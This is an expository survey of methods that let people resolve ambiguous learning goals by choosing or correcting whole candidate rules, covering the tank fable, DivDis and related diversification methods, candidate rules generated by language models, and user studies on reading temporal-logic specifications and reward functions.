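# Asking people to choose or correct whole rules instead of labeling single cases

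## Asking about a whole rule instead of a single case

A program that learns from examples has to infer a general rule from a limited set of cases, and usually more than one rule fits them. Someone who marks forty emails as unwanted may mean advertising, mail from strangers, or mail full of links. If all forty emails have all three properties, the data does not show which one the person meant. More data of the same kind will not help, so the program has to guess or ask.

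Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a learner should choose its questions. Settles noted in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009) that most of its methods ask about single cases, such as whether a particular email is unwanted. But a learner can also ask about rules. It can show several rules and have the person pick one, describe what the rules would do, contrast them through examples, or propose one and ask where it goes wrong.

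### The tank fable

The usual illustration is a fable in which researchers train a neural network to find enemy tanks in photographs of a forest. The network does very well. Then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the ones without tanks were all taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, found that they differ on the decade, the army, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and even which set of pictures was the sunny one. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank detection in Los Angeles about half a century earlier and suggesting that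 the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay on the legend found no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

This problem has occurred in practice. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues relay an account from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose lab trained a classifier to recognize types of bugs on microscope slides. The lab had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the air bubbles in the slides varied from day to day, so the classifier learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the bugs.

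Suppose a learner can't tell whether the rule it should learn is "tank" or "sunny", but can ask a person questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how a conventional active learner might proceed. Brightness is a very simple property, so the learner probably finds that rule first. To work out how bright a picture must be, it then shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and answers "not a tank" every time, so the learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks.

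Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with all the cloudy photographs below 0.3 and all the sunny ones above 0.7. Any threshold in between fits the data. The learner shows a gray field at 0.5 and gets a "no", so it moves the threshold above 0.5. It tries 0.6, gets another "no", and so on. Every answer is true and halves the remaining range. After ten answers, the learner has narrowed its threshold to within 0.0004, but it still has the wrong rule.

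The alternative is to ask "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", as a human looking at the same photographs might. A single answer is enough to identify the category.

A single label could also have settled whether the user meant tanks or sunshine, if the learner had shown the user a tank under cloud or an empty field in sunshine. So being single cases was not the only problem with the gray fields. Yudkowsky distinguishes finding the exact edge of a concept, assuming the basic idea is right, from noticing that the person could have meant a different concept. A learner that never considers "tank" as a possible concept has no reason to look for a tank under cloud.

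### Rules, cases and what an answer removes

A few terms make this easier to state. A *candidate rule* is a hypothesis that fits the data so far and might be what the person means. It may be a formula, a program, a sentence or a trained classifier. The *target rule* is the one the person actually intends. The *version space* is the set of candidate rules that the answers received so far have not ruled out. If H is the collection of rules the learner can consider at all, and it has seen cases x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, then the version space is

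V = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

An *instance label* is a person's answer about one case, such as "yes, this is a tank". Learning theorists call a request for this label a membership query. A person gives *rule-level feedback* by choosing a whole candidate rule, rejecting it, or giving a case that it gets wrong.

A *distinguishing example* is a case on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. When only two candidates are left, labeling one such case is enough to choose between them, because either label contradicts one of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this to learn formulas that describe sequences of events. The method can take two candidate formulas and build a small machine that accepts exactly the sequences that only one of them accepts. Any sequence the machine accepts can be used as a question.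 If it accepts none, the two formulas mean the same thing, so no question is needed.

None of this helps if the target rule was never in H. In the story of the gray fields, H contained only thresholds on brightness. The questions shrank the version space efficiently, but "tank" was never in it, and no label could add it.

### Cases that people cannot label

People may be unable to label the distinguishing examples that, in theory, seem to be all a learner needs. The best-known evidence for this comes from Eric Baum and Kevin Lang, who in 1992 tried to train a neural network on handwritten characters by having the learning algorithm generate images and asking people what they showed.

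An earlier paper, Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explains how the algorithm chose its questions. It takes one example from each of two classes, so the correct label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The algorithm asks for the label of the midpoint, keeps the half of the line that contains the change, and repeats, so that b questions locate the change to b bits of accuracy. Enough of these points determine the weights of one unit in the network. With a computer supplying the labels, the method learned randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units and classified 98% or more of new cases correctly. The standard training method had failed on much smaller versions of these problems.

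It broke down when people supplied the labels. The midpoint between a picture of a "5" and a picture of a "7" is a blend of the two. Settles describes many of the generated images as hybrid characters with no natural meaning, and Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, writes that they often looked meaningless to the labelers. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that people gave very inconsistent answers about such images. They add that studies in cognitive psychology find that people are typically inconsistent about where exactly a concept ends.

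There seem to be two difficulties here. One is that most made-up inputs are not pictures of anything. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) gives the example of sorting flowers from black-and-white images of N × N pixels. The vast majority of the 2^(N×N) possible images do not show a flower, so the question "which species is this?" has no answer. Learners can avoid this by picking their questions from a stock of real cases, although a stock collected in the same way as the training data may contain no cloudy tanks. A modern image generator could also draw a convincing one.

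The other difficulty would remain even with better pictures. A search for the exact boundary between "5" and "7" leads to cases where people have no settled opinion, and a character halfway between the two is ambiguous however well it is drawn. This problem affects questions that refine a boundary much more than questions that separate two distinct concepts. For example, a tank under cloud is still clearly a tank. Baum and Lang's result is therefore weaker evidence against labels in general than it may seem.

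Labels can also be hard to give when the task is unambiguous. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants software to blur every face in her photographs except her own. An active learner that picks the most informative photograph may well pick a crowd scene, since a crowd contains people with every combination of attributes. Alice then has to mark each face correctly, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

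### The alignment proposal

Questions of this kind entered AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, largely through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as one of eight research topics, taking the name from a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In the 2016 version of the fable, the army wants a classifier to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet tanks in its data are in the sun. Taylor and colleagues want the classifier to recognize that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and to ask the user for clarification, but only when it has to.

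They set a high bar. The guarantees they have in mind are of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", so a method that is right 95% of the time does not qualify. The closest existing approach they discuss is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, due to Li, Littman and Walsh (2008). Jessica Taylor's talk on the agenda, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, presents it as a game:

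- Some true rule h* sits in the learner's collection H. For each input x it gives a probability, say the probability that a person would call the picture a cat.
- When an input arrives, the learner may state its own estimate of that probability. If the estimate is off by more than a fixed margin ε, the learner loses the game.
- Or it may output the symbol ⊥, meaning "ambiguous", and then see a label from a person.

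The learner has to avoid losing while outputting ⊥ only a limited number of times. It keeps every rule that has done well so far, answers when those rules agree to within ε, and outputs ⊥ when they do not. If it has kept both the "tank type" and "brightness" rules, it outputs ⊥ for a bright picture of an American tank, because the two rules disagree.

This works with high probability for small finite sets of rules and for simple linear rules. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the result is far from applying to neural networks, and that the guarantee holds only if H contains the right rule.

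Almost all of these methods collect instance labels. The exception is a 2016 result by Beygelzimer and colleagues, in which the learner may request counterexamples to a hypothesis. This speeds up learning exponentially in some cases. Taylor and colleagues call it promising, but suspect that people will need more transparent hypotheses to work efficiently with such a learner.

Arbital's page is closer to rule-level feedback. It proposes that the learner describe the rival concepts in words or, if pictures are easier, generate new pictures that tell them apart. One of its rough ideas for finding the rivals is to block the concept already learned and see whether a substantially different one can still fit the data. This is similar to training several output layers, or heads, of one network to disagree.

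A commenter on the page doubted that finding rivals is the hard part. The commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say when shown two proposed classifications of a new image, so the real question is whether the system is motivated to ask. The reply was that a system still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what one wants, cannot assume it has already solved that problem. The commenter's argument looks stronger now than it would have then, since a language model can readily list several readings of an ambiguous request. But someone still has to ask the person which reading they meant.

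### Four ways to put the question

There are four main forms the question can take. For the tank classifier they would look something like this:

- *Read the rules and choose.* The person sees the candidates themselves, as formulas, code or sentences, and picks one: "contains a tank" or "average brightness above 0.5".
- *Choose among described behaviors.* The person reads about a kind of situation and picks the right outcome. For pictures taken under cloud, should the system flag all of them, none of them, or the ones with tanks?
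- *Judge contrasting examples.* The person sees a cloudy photograph with a tank and a sunny one without, and accepts or rejects each.
- *Give a counterexample to one proposed rule.* The learner proposes "sunny pictures", and the person either confirms that this is exactly right or supplies a picture that the rule gets wrong. Learning theory calls this an equivalence query.

Reading the rules is the most direct of these, but it works only if people understand them, and people often do not understand formal rules. *STL* (2023) studied whether people can check a system's behavior against specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and when. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently interpretable by humans, and that experts in formal methods were overconfident on this point.

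A question can describe what a rule does instead of showing its formula. In Alice's case, one edited photograph fits several programs: blur everyone but Alice, blur everyone who is not smiling, or blur everyone who is not blonde. The tool that Barnaby and colleagues built describes an imaginary photograph of Alice, who is blonde and smiling, with a smiling person who is not blonde and a blonde person who is not smiling. It then asks who should stay unblurred, which Alice can answer without reading code or marking up a photograph of a crowd. "Only Alice" points to the first program, "Alice and the smiling person" to the second, and "Alice and the blonde person" to the third.

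Giving a counterexample is the most demanding kind of answer, because the person has to come up with a case instead of reacting to one. Settles saw few practical applications for equivalence queries because people often cannot describe exactly the concept they have in mind, and if they could, they might as well write the rule by hand. The first reason seems right for a "yes" answer, which requires certainty about the whole rule. It is less convincing for a "no" answer, which needs only one counterexample, since someone who could never define a tank can still produce a photograph of one on a cloudy day.

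Judging contrasting examples falls between the two kinds of feedback. The person labels single cases, but the learner picks cases on which the candidate rules disagree and counts each label as a vote for some rules and against others. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool of this kind for choosing between formal versions of a written request, such as text-matching patterns or access-control policies. In their experiments, it worked significantly better than showing users the candidate expressions. It also helped catch requests for which none of the candidates was right.

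## Training and generating candidate rules that disagree

Asking a person which rule they mean only works if the candidate rules differ. Researchers often train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and average the predictions to improve accuracy. Such a set of networks, called an ensemble, is a poor source of differing rules because every member tends to learn the same easy one. For example, ten networks trained on the tank photographs would most likely all learn to detect brightness.

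### Why ordinary ensembles learn one rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this clearly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image places a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck, so either half is enough to get every label right. The networks they trained relied entirely on the digit, and ensembles did not fix this. They also proved, for a small network on a simplified dataset, that training puts far more weight on the simple feature than on a more complex one that predicts the label equally well.

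Yunis (2026) gives an intuitive explanation in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Training adjusts a network in response to its errors. Once the network gets an example right using the digit, almost no error remains on that example, so little pushes the network to learn about the car. A new random starting point does not change this.

Ensembles can do better when several features are equally simple, because different members may then rely on different features. Shah and colleagues saw some improvement in that case. But "tank" and "sunny" are not equally simple, and in general there is no reason to expect the rule a person means to be among the simplest.

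### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed training the candidates together, with a penalty for being too alike. Their method, DivDis, needs both labeled and unlabeled data. In their running example, the labeled set contains cows on grass and camels on sand, so "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" both fit it perfectly. The unlabeled set comes from the setting where the classifier will be used, and it includes some cows on sand and camels on grass. The learner needs these mixed pictures, but nobody has to label them in advance.

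Training works as follows:

1. One shared network turns each picture into a list of features. Several heads sit on top of it, and each computes its own probability of "cow".
2. On the labeled pictures, every head learns to give the correct label.
3. On the unlabeled pictures, a penalty grows when one head's answers give away another's.
4. Another penalty grows when a head's overall share of "cow" answers on the unlabeled pictures is far from what one would expect.

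For heads f₁ to f_N, the total loss is

Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where L_label is the ordinary classification loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two penalties. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ_{a,b} p(ŷᵢ=a, ŷⱼ=b) log [ p(ŷᵢ=a, ŷⱼ=b) / ( p(ŷᵢ=a) p(ŷⱼ=b) ) ]

This is zero exactly when the predictions are statistically independent, meaning that one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. L_reg measures how far a head's mix of answers is from a mix chosen in advance, such as the one in the labeled data:

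L_reg(fᵢ) = Σ_a p(ŷᵢ=a) log [ p(ŷᵢ=a) / p(y=a) ]

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would be simpler, but it would give the person no new rule to choose from. A head would disagree most with another by predicting its exact opposite on the unlabeled pictures, and the opposite of an animal detector still relies on the animal.

A small example shows how the penalties deal with this. Suppose there are 100 unlabeled pictures, 25 for each combination of animal and background, and the expected mix is half cows and half camels. With natural logarithms, the penalties for four possible pairs of heads are:

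| Pair of heads | Pictures on which they disagree | L_MI | L_reg, both heads added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and a copy of it | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Animal and its exact opposite | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Animal and "always cow" | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Animal and background | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information is as high for opposite heads as for identical ones, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's. L_MI doesn't penalize the "always cow" head, since a constant answer is independent of everything, but L_reg does. Only the animal and background heads avoid both penalties.

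### Selecting a head

Once the learner has an animal head and a background head, it needs outside information to choose between them. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

The most efficient way to choose among the heads is to ask for labels on the pictures they disagree about most. The learner scores each unlabeled picture x by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. A picture of a cow on sand would score near the top. A person labels the m pictures with the highest scores, and the learner keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

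The person can also label pictures drawn at random. This can be done before the heads exist, but many of the labels will be wasted on pictures where the heads agree, such as cows on grass. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label on a disputed image was enough to find the better head, while random labeling worked with 32 labels.

Both of these ways collect instance labels. The other way is rule-level feedback, in which a person looks at heat maps showing which part of an image each head relied on and picks a head. On MNIST-CIFAR, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph. Anyone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose a head from a single training image, even though both heads give that image the same label. Choosing a head this way therefore doesn't require an example on which the heads disagree. It does require people to read the maps correctly,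 and Lee and colleagues relied on their own reading of seven images here.

### What DivDis achieved

The method did very well in 2022 on benchmarks built to have this problem. One, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and background did not match, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of two independently trained networks hardly helped, at 36.0%, because neither had learned the right rule. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, or 77.5% without L_reg.

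On Waterbirds and a similar benchmark of celebrity faces, DivDis also did better with four labeled target images than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

DivDis had a weaker result on a set of chest X-rays, where the shortcut occurred naturally. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead. For sick patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

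Lee and colleagues also tried images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label on its own. With four heads, the best accuracy for each block was 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. The heads barely learned the rule for the hardest block, since guessing gives 50% and the upper bound they report for that block is 68.7%.

### How many labels a choice needs

Lee and colleagues prove a bound for random labels. Let Δ be the accuracy gap between the two best heads, and let δ be the allowed probability of picking the wrong one. Then

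m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to choose among N heads. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent results is likely to stray from its true value. For one head, the chance that its measured accuracy is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The chance that this happens to any of the N heads is at most N times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head still comes out on top. Setting 2N exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

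For two heads, a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, this is 2(1.386 + 2.996) / 0.04, or about 220 labels. Going from two heads to four raises it only to 254. With two heads, halving the gap to 0.1 raises it to 877. Adding candidates therefore takes few extra labels compared with having two that are almost equally good.

Most of the experiments used only 16 labels, all for the pictures the heads disagreed on most. The bound does not apply to these experiments because it assumes that the labeled pictures are a random sample of the target data. A head's score on the most disputed pictures may be quite different from its overall accuracy.

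Disputed pictures are also far more informative. When two heads give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a correct label shows which one is right. Suppose they disagree on half of all pictures and the better head is right on 70% of those. Its accuracy over all pictures is then higher by 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, the same gap as before. If the learner draws pictures at random from the disputed half, a similar argument shows that 38 labels are enough. If the heads disagree on only a fifth of the pictures, a gap of 0.2 means that the better head is right on all of them, so one correct label is enough to identify it.

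DivDis, though, selects the pictures its heads disagree on most rather than a random sample of disputed ones. If the head that is better overall is wrong on those few pictures, the learner will choose the worse head. The case for 16 labels therefore rests on experiments, using benchmarks where one head was usually much better than the other.

### When the heads miss the rules people mean

In the table above, the animal and background heads were independent because the unlabeled set had equal numbers of every combination. Real data is rarely so balanced. Suppose only 10 of the 100 pictures are mixed, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The correct pair of rules then has mutual information of 0.37, more than half the maximum. The heads can lower this penalty by disagreeing about ordinary cows on grass, which makes both worse.

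At the other extreme, every unlabeled picture might be mixed. The animal and background rules would then disagree every time, so plain disagreement would be the right training goal. D-BAT, a rival method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains for this. The argument for independence therefore applies only to one kind of unlabeled data.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern in experiments. DivDis did best when the two rules were uncorrelated in the unlabeled data, and D-BAT when they always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from these conditions.

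*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, ACE, which trains the heads to disagree on only some of the pictures. The user sets a minimum share of unlabeled pictures on which the rules should differ, say 10%. In each round, the learner finds the pictures on which the heads already disagree most, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree about them more confidently. It does not train them to disagree about the rest, such as ordinary pictures of cows on grass.

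Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets while varying how often the two rules conflicted. ACE did best when the stated minimum share of conflicting cases was true and fairly close to the actual share. With a minimum of 50%, it performed poorly on data where the rules conflicted less often. A user who doesn't know the share can try several minimums and watch for a jump in the loss on held-out data, but Daniels and colleagues describe their threshold for a jump as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

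This last problem is fundamental. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any set of n test cases, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data, agree with each other on at most half of the test cases, and are all no better than guessing. Rules can therefore disagree without any of them being one a person might mean. The network's architecture and earlier training have to steer it toward sensible rules. In their experiments, choosing the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no single network was best on both of the datasets they compared. Adding more heads did not make up for the drop.

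More recent work mostly uses diverse rules to improve predictions, without asking a person to choose among them. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's last layer with many small classifiers, each trained to focus on different features and examples. On nine real-world datasets, this often beat earlier methods on the group with the lowest accuracy. These results don't show that any one classifier matches a rule a person would recognize.

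Yunis tried to do without unlabeled target data. His method trains a network, finds the directions in its weights that matter most, and then trains a new network that cannot use them. This is close to the idea on Arbital's page of blocking the concept already learned. It worked on MNIST-CIFAR, where later networks relied heavily on the photograph. On larger image networks, it scored 30.4% on a transfer task, barely better than an ordinary ensemble's 29.8%, apparently because the new networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Directly penalizing similarity between the networks' internal representations raised the score to 35.7%.

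None of the methods Yunis tried clearly improved on ordinary ensembles for language modeling. When he penalized similar representations, the networks learned to represent text differently but still made much the same predictions. He considers the general problem still open.

### Candidates written by language models

A single language model can write several different rules, even though it is difficult to train language models to differ from one another. When the rule is something like a formula, a program or a sentence, this is usually much easier than training heads, and it needs no unlabeled data.

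Prasad and colleagues list four sources of candidates for their tool:

- different language models, whose training may lead them to read a request differently
- several samples from one model, perhaps with more randomness or with prompts for different readings
- small mechanical changes to an expression
- changes that reflect mistakes people are known to make

They illustrate the need for alternatives with a request for a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that accepts dates written as day, month, year. GPT-5's answer in September 2025 put the month first, allowing 01 to 12 in the first position and 01 to 31 in the second, so it would reject 25-12-2026. When asked for a pattern that also checked whether the date exists, GPT-5 gave a much longer expression. As printed, it rejects 05-03-2026 and accepts the bare string "29". Few people would notice either mistake by reading the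 patterns.

Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but many requests have no single correct reading. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a pattern for the countries of North America, where including the Caribbean depends on what the person wants. In such cases, the most useful candidates are expressions for the different reasonable readings.

Repeated sampling may have the same problem as an ordinary ensemble, since every sample comes from the same model. Prasad and colleagues point out that a model may share its users' misconceptions about a formal language. If so, four samples could easily all contain the same mistake.

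Building candidates from known misconceptions can avoid this problem. For example, an asterisk in a regular expression means that the preceding item may repeat any number of times, but people used to searching for files may think it stands for any text. A tool designed to handle this confusion can take an expression with an asterisk and add the version that someone with the other meaning in mind would have wanted. A random change would more often produce a rule that nobody would mean, and asking about it would waste a question.

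This works only where someone has already studied the mistakes, as researchers have for regular expressions and temporal logic. For a one-off request in plain English, there is usually no list of known mistakes, so the learner has to rely on the model to generate different readings.

### How many to offer, and which are really different

Prasad and colleagues suggest a default of about four candidates. They expect that many more would eventually bore or overwhelm people, but people can't choose a reasonable rule if it's left out.

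The right number of candidate rules depends on how the learner asks about them. If people read the rules, each extra rule gives them more to read and compare. If they judge examples instead, one answer can count for or against every candidate at once. In the best case, each yes-or-no answer removes half of the remaining candidates, so two answers are enough to narrow four candidates to one, and four answers are enough for sixteen.

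The number of trained heads should roughly match the number of distinct rules that fit the data, which isn't known in advance. Two heads did worse than four on the images made of four blocks. But Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two on their benchmarks, and DivDis became less accurate as they increased the number toward 64.

Counting candidates is only meaningful after removing duplicates, because two expressions can look different but match exactly the same strings. For example, "one a followed by any number of further a's" is equivalent to "one or more a's". If three out of four candidates are equivalent, the person has only two distinct options and no basis for choosing among the three.

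For some formal languages, a program can check exactly whether two candidate rules disagree. It searches for a case that only one of them accepts, and merges the two if there is none. Prasad and colleagues' tool does this for regular expressions, access-control policies and temporal logic before it asks the user anything.

Such an exact check isn't possible in practice for neural networks, so Lee and colleagues define two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answer on every picture in the unlabeled set. This is easy to compute, but the result depends on which pictures the set contains. If it had no mixed pictures, the animal and background heads would count as the same rule.

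A similar test could work for candidates written as sentences. A language model can apply each sentence to the same collection of cases, and the learner can merge sentences that give the same answer in every case. The collection should include unusual cases, since those are often where two readings of a request give different answers.

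## Asking people to read the rules and choose

Once a learner has several candidate rules that really differ, it can show them to a person and ask which one is right. The person then has to work out from a rule's text what it will do in situations they haven't seen. In experiments, even experts have been surprisingly bad at this.

### Judging a specification in temporal logic

The most direct test is *STL*, in which Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which limits where an agent may be and when. They judged whether every plan that met the specification would win.

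A simple made-up specification might look like this:

F[0,10](at flag) ∧ F[11,20](at home)

F means "at some time in this interval" and ∧ means "and", so blue must be at the flag at some point up to step 10 and at home at some point between steps 11 and 20. Many plans that meet this specification would win, but it doesn't require blue to avoid a red agent. Some plans that meet it would therefore lose, which makes the specification invalid.

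Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan meeting it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases and rated their confidence in every answer.

On average, they got 45% right. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged about 50%.

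The errors leaned toward approval. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu, Leahy and Mann suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who pictured blue walking sensibly around the red agent in the example above would approve it for this reason.

Confidence was almost no help in spotting the errors. People were slightly more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.28.

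Accuracy also did not differ significantly between specifications shown as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees, although participants preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main problem.

An approval bias does the most damage when most candidates are wrong, which is the normal situation for a learner with several of them. Suppose that one of four candidates is right, and that a reader approves the right rule 70% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. The chance that an approved rule is the right one is then

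(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.28

Before the reader said anything, it was 0.25.

### Making people show their work

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tried to make people think harder. It gave 55 people a similar grid game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group only read the specifications. Two other groups also had to draw routes before answering. They needed three routes that met the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that met it and lost to answer "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether each route met the specification.

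Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The control group scored 62% and the groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%, but the difference was not significant. Drawing routes took about twice as long.

The routes people drew may explain why drawing them helped so little. On invalid specifications, the people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that met the specification. They understood it well enough to find three winning routes, but finding winning routes can't show that there are no losing ones. One participant had a better approach: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the specification would let it get caught.

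People may also have reached some of the correct answers for the wrong reason. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification, so a person could reject an invalid specification because of a losing route that it didn't allow.

The approval bias did not clearly reappear, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The different design may explain this, as people chose between two answers instead of three and judged only ten specifications, all fairly long. However, Siu, Leahy and Mann found a similar bias when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The low accuracy seems well established, but the bias seems somewhat less certain.

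### Choosing between two reward functions

Siu, Leahy and Mann proposed a different fix, which is to show people several specifications and ask which one is valid, so that nobody can approve them all. They did not test this, but Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested the same kind of choice with reward functions in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A reward function scores what an agent does, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get the highest total score it can.

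Eleven people with research experience in reinforcement learning took part. The agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid with food and water in the corners, and its goal was to spend as little time hungry as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each reward function was a weighted sum of a few variables, such as whether the agent was hungry or thirsty. Participants watched 12 sample runs, ranked from best to worst, and then chose which of two reward functions fit that ranking. The right choice was the function that produced better agents after training.

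When participants read the two functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The functions were much shorter than a typical computer program, but it was difficult to predict what an agent would learn to do with them. One participant complained of having to "guess what will happen". For example, a reward for not being thirsty might help the agent eat more often or keep it standing next to the water, depending on the other weights. Forcing a choice may remove the approval bias, but the reader still has to make this prediction.

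Participants did much better when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the ranking. The score counts the pairs of runs that the function and the expert put in the same order, P, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, Q. If there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. A reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. If the function's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs, the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

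With this score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. This mostly shows that people can pick the larger of two numbers. The useful information came from the ranked runs, and a program could have compared the scores without anyone reading a reward function. The comparison also doesn't count the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

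The score seems more useful when a person is writing the rule. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted reward functions for a landing task with or without the score. Agents trained on the functions adjusted with the score reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, though both estimates are rough.

### What a choice reveals when no option is right

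*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a designer picks the best of a small set of reward functions. Unlike the methods discussed so far, which ask for the correct rule, it can learn from the choice even if all the options are wrong.

In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the best flight in her training set, a $7 nonstop. While she does this, the assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

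To find the missing penalty, the learner shows Alice two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would make the assistant buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the $7 nonstop than either flight, but of the two functions, she prefers the one that leads to the $8 flight. If the two flights are otherwise alike, her choice suggests that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight.

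The learner doesn't treat the chosen function as correct. It assumes only that the function leads to relatively good behavior in the training environment. If V(w) is the true value, to Alice, of the behavior that option w would produce there, then the probability that she picks w is

P(w) = exp(β V(w)) / Σ exp(β V(w′))

where the sum runs over all the options w′ on offer and β measures how reliably she picks the best one.

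Suppose β is 1 and the learner thinks Alice's penalty for overnight flights is either 3 or 0. If it is 3, the $8 flight is worth 1 more to her than the $6 flight, and she picks it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If it is 0, the $8 flight is worth 2 less, and she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If the learner started out thinking the two penalties equally likely, her choice of the $8 flight raises the probability of a penalty of 3 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86.

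Small sets have an advantage because the learner can eventually learn Alice's whole ranking of the available reward functions by asking her to compare them in pairs. If she chooses once from all of them, it finds out only which one is best. With five functions, there are 120 possible rankings but only 5 possible winners. The learner picks each set to maximize the information it expects to gain about Alice's true preferences, while avoiding sets where her answer would be close to random.

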